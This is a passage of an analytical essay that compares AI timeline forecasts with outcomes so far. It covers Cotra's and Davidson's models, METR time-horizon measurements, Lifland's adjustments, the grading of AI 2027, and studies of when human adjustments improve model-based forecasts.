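With Davidson's original settings, AI could perform every cognitive task around 2040. Crox made two changes:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
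| Original settings | About 2040 |
| With measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| With AI of late 2024 already able to do 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| With both changes | Late 2028 |

The second change lowers the compute requirement. Crox put the effective compute of the best AI systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP. If those systems could already do 2.5% of the tasks, Davidson's gap puts the requirement a little over five orders of magnitude higher, at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original setting.

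Crox then built three scenarios outside the interactive model, two of which allow for a slowdown in spending. The scenarios reach full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035, with an average of about 2030. The AI Futures Project likewise reports that Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and takes this as a sign that the method was sound. But those measurements alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift, which is larger, comes from the 2.5%, Crox's judgement of what AI could do in 2024. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data.

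One of the three scenarios has nearly failed already. In the aggressive one, AI fully automates all tasks by the end of 2026.

### Would wider judgement have caught the error?

Cotra acknowledged a weakness in her model, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her overall forecast was still within two years of the model's, so her wider judgement did not correct for this weakness.

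Cotra's judgement about how quickly algorithms improve made her model worse. She had three pieces of evidence. The image-classification study by Hernandez and Brown gave a halving time of 16 months. The same study reported that commercial software for certain optimisation problems had halved its solution time every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a halving time of 24 to 42 months for her model.

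Frontier AI algorithms have improved at a measured 3x a year, which halves the compute needed for a given result every seven and a half months. All her sources gave rates that were too slow, and her adjustment made her estimate even slower. Her reason, that algorithms improve unusually fast on narrow tasks, was sensible, but later research pointed to a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slower on tasks that have become easy, such as matching a 2012 image classifier, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

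Here is the twelve-order-of-magnitude calculation again, with everything except algorithms held at Alexander's figures for what Cotra expected:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.3x, roughly what Cotra used | 22 years |
| 1.7x, the image-classification trend | 18 years |
| 3x, later measurements | 13 years |

Using the published trend unchanged would have removed about four years of the error. It would have left most of it.

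Other people's judgement had a mixed record. Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, though he had two more years of data. Nostalgebraist, whose main complaint was about Moore's law, mentioned almost in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Yudkowsky thought the timelines were too long, but for reasons unrelated to the algorithm forecast. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead gave later dates for transformative AI than Cotra's model did with their inputs.

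Since Cotra admitted she had barely studied this input, she had little reason to shift it in one direction but good reason to give it a wide range. If she had considered the three rates in the table equally likely, and ignored every other uncertainty, she would have assigned a one-in-three chance to the gap closing by about 2033. Her spreadsheet gave 17% by 2036.

### When forecasters adjusted a trend or a model

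In January 2026, Cotra made a much shorter-range forecast, of METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks at the end of that year, which is now close. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best measured model could then manage tasks of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

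Within two months METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR's set contained 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. In March she wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

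METR's November measurement was about a working week, or 40 hours.

| Method | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours |
| Five hours, doubling every four months for a year | 40 hours |
| Cotra's guess in March | Over 100 hours |
| METR's measurement in November | About 40 hours |

Her January adjustment improved on the long-run trend but was too small. Her March revision has so far overshot by more than the January forecast fell short. The comparison is inexact because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by November, which may have lowered the measured horizon. The year also has a few weeks left, though another month at the current pace would lengthen the horizon by only about a fifth.

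The recent trend did best, and a forecaster could have used it in January. Kokotajlo had mentioned a doubling time of about four months in December 2025, but he also thought it more likely than not that trends like this one would slow within a year or two, as companies ran out of room to expand a newer kind of training. Even extending a trend takes judgement about which stretch of the past to extend, and that choice accounts for a factor of two here.

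#### Lifland against his model

Lifland is the clearest example of a forecaster departing from a model's result. In April 2025 his group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. His date will prove closer than the model's only if a superhuman coder arrives after about September 2029.

At the end of 2025, his forecast seemed to be doing better than the old model's. His group had corrected several mistakes in that model, including a bug in how it calculated AI's contribution to research, and the new model's date was three years later than the old one's. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project repeated his view that 2030 looked "more right" than the old model's date.

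By November that was much less clear. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An AI that fully automates AI research must also be able to do the coding, so this forecast implies a superhuman coder before either of the 2025 dates. If the new forecast is right, the old model's date was about a year too late, Lifland's was about two or three years too late, and the improved model's was four or more years too late.

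His reason for the adjustment was still correct, because the model's mistakes did make its date too early given its own assumptions. But other errors in the model, or AI progress that nobody had foreseen, may have outweighed those mistakes. Fixing known errors doesn't bring a forecast closer to the truth if the remaining errors had been offsetting them.

Something similar happened with the next forecast. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the new model's. By April 2026, he had moved it to slightly before the date the model had given in December. The AI Futures Project explained that agentic coding had progressed faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months.

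By contrast, Kokotajlo's experience favours intuition. In December 2025, he had an intuition that events would follow *AI 2027* a year or two late. He largely set it aside in favour of the model, although he noted that his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had been almost entirely intuitive and had held up well. Evidence from 2026 has so far moved toward his intuition.

The record slightly favours unadjusted model forecasts, but it amounts to little more than one observation. Cotra's adjustment to algorithms and both of Lifland's adjustments pushed dates later, and all three now look less accurate for the same reason, which is that AI then improved quickly. If progress had stalled in 2026, the same adjustments would look like improvements. Lifland's superhuman coder forecast could still prove more accurate than the model's if the November evidence turns out to be misleading.

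### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* made many predictions that could be checked early. It drew on both models and judgement, so grading it tests the two combined. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. A score of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

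They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results varied a great deal:

| Quantity | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group them into categories first, which gives between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI automates coding 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen in December 2027, and at 84%, in May 2027.

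A mistake in the group's published graph of its model's projected time horizons made the forecast look less accurate than the model was. Actual time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model set to the scenario's speed. On this measure, that model, which the group later replaced, was almost exactly right. This is only limited support for the model, because curves that fit the first nine months equally well can later diverge by years.

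Forecasters outside the group made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest to analyse a survey of predictions for 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

By July more data had raised the grade to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. The rise from 65% isn't a like-for-like improvement, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had fallen especially far behind the forecast. It had also begun to grade AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal systems.

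The numbers don't cover some clear misses. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. The AI Futures Project judged the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate, and the scenario's prediction of a six-month Chinese lag was close to the measured seven. Its largest quantitative error was in predicting public attention to AI.

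*AI 2027* showed its authors' most likely year for AGI, and their medians were later, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. Counting from publication to the middle of each year, AGI arrives after 27 months in the scenario and 39 months at his median, so his median implied about 70% of the scenario's pace. Both of the group's grades are close to or above 70%. On this evidence, his judgement that the world would probably move more slowly than his scenario has held up well.

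The grading has one serious weakness, its estimates of how much AI speeds up research. The August estimate was far behind the scenario, but METR's estimate in November was five months ahead of it. Research at AI companies can't have changed that much in three months, so at least one of the estimates was probably far off. Forecasts of rapid progress depend most on this speed-up.

### Adjusting forecasts in other fields

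Fields with thousands of known outcomes give better evidence about judgement in general. The closest parallel is how companies forecast demand for their products. Software produces an initial forecast, and planners change it when they think they have information that the software lacks.

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners were much less successful when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them, and their increases were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues took as a sign of optimism.

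An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error. Small adjustments rarely overshoot, so when they make a forecast worse, it is mostly because they go in the wrong direction. A planner who makes a large change probably has a definite reason, such as a sales promotion next month, while one who makes a small change may be reacting to noise or may feel that a forecast ought to be touched up.

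Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove, David Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies in which a formula and human judges predicted the same things about people, such as a diagnosis or success in a job. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the judges in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest.

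These results support formulas more strongly than the demand forecasts do, partly because they come from a different comparison. Grove and colleagues compared experts with formulas, whereas Fildes and colleagues studied experts who had already seen the formula's forecast. A timeline forecaster who adjusts a model is in the same position as the experts Fildes and colleagues studied.

Neither result transfers easily to AI timelines. The formulas in the psychological studies were typically based on past cases with known outcomes, and they were more accurate largely because they applied the same weights every time. Nobody can fit a timeline model this way, because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Many of the model's inputs are the forecaster's own guesses, so choosing the model over the forecaster often means choosing one of her judgements over another. The demand planners also learned every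 few weeks or months whether they had been right, while Cotra waited about five years to learn that her figure for algorithms was too low. She still doesn't know whether her compute requirement was also too low.

The difference between large and small adjustments probably transfers best to AI timelines, since it depends on whether the person has a specific reason. In Meehl's famous example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A war that stopped the supply of advanced chips would be a similar reason to overrule a timeline model. Lifland's worry about unknown mistakes was much more general, and applies to every model.
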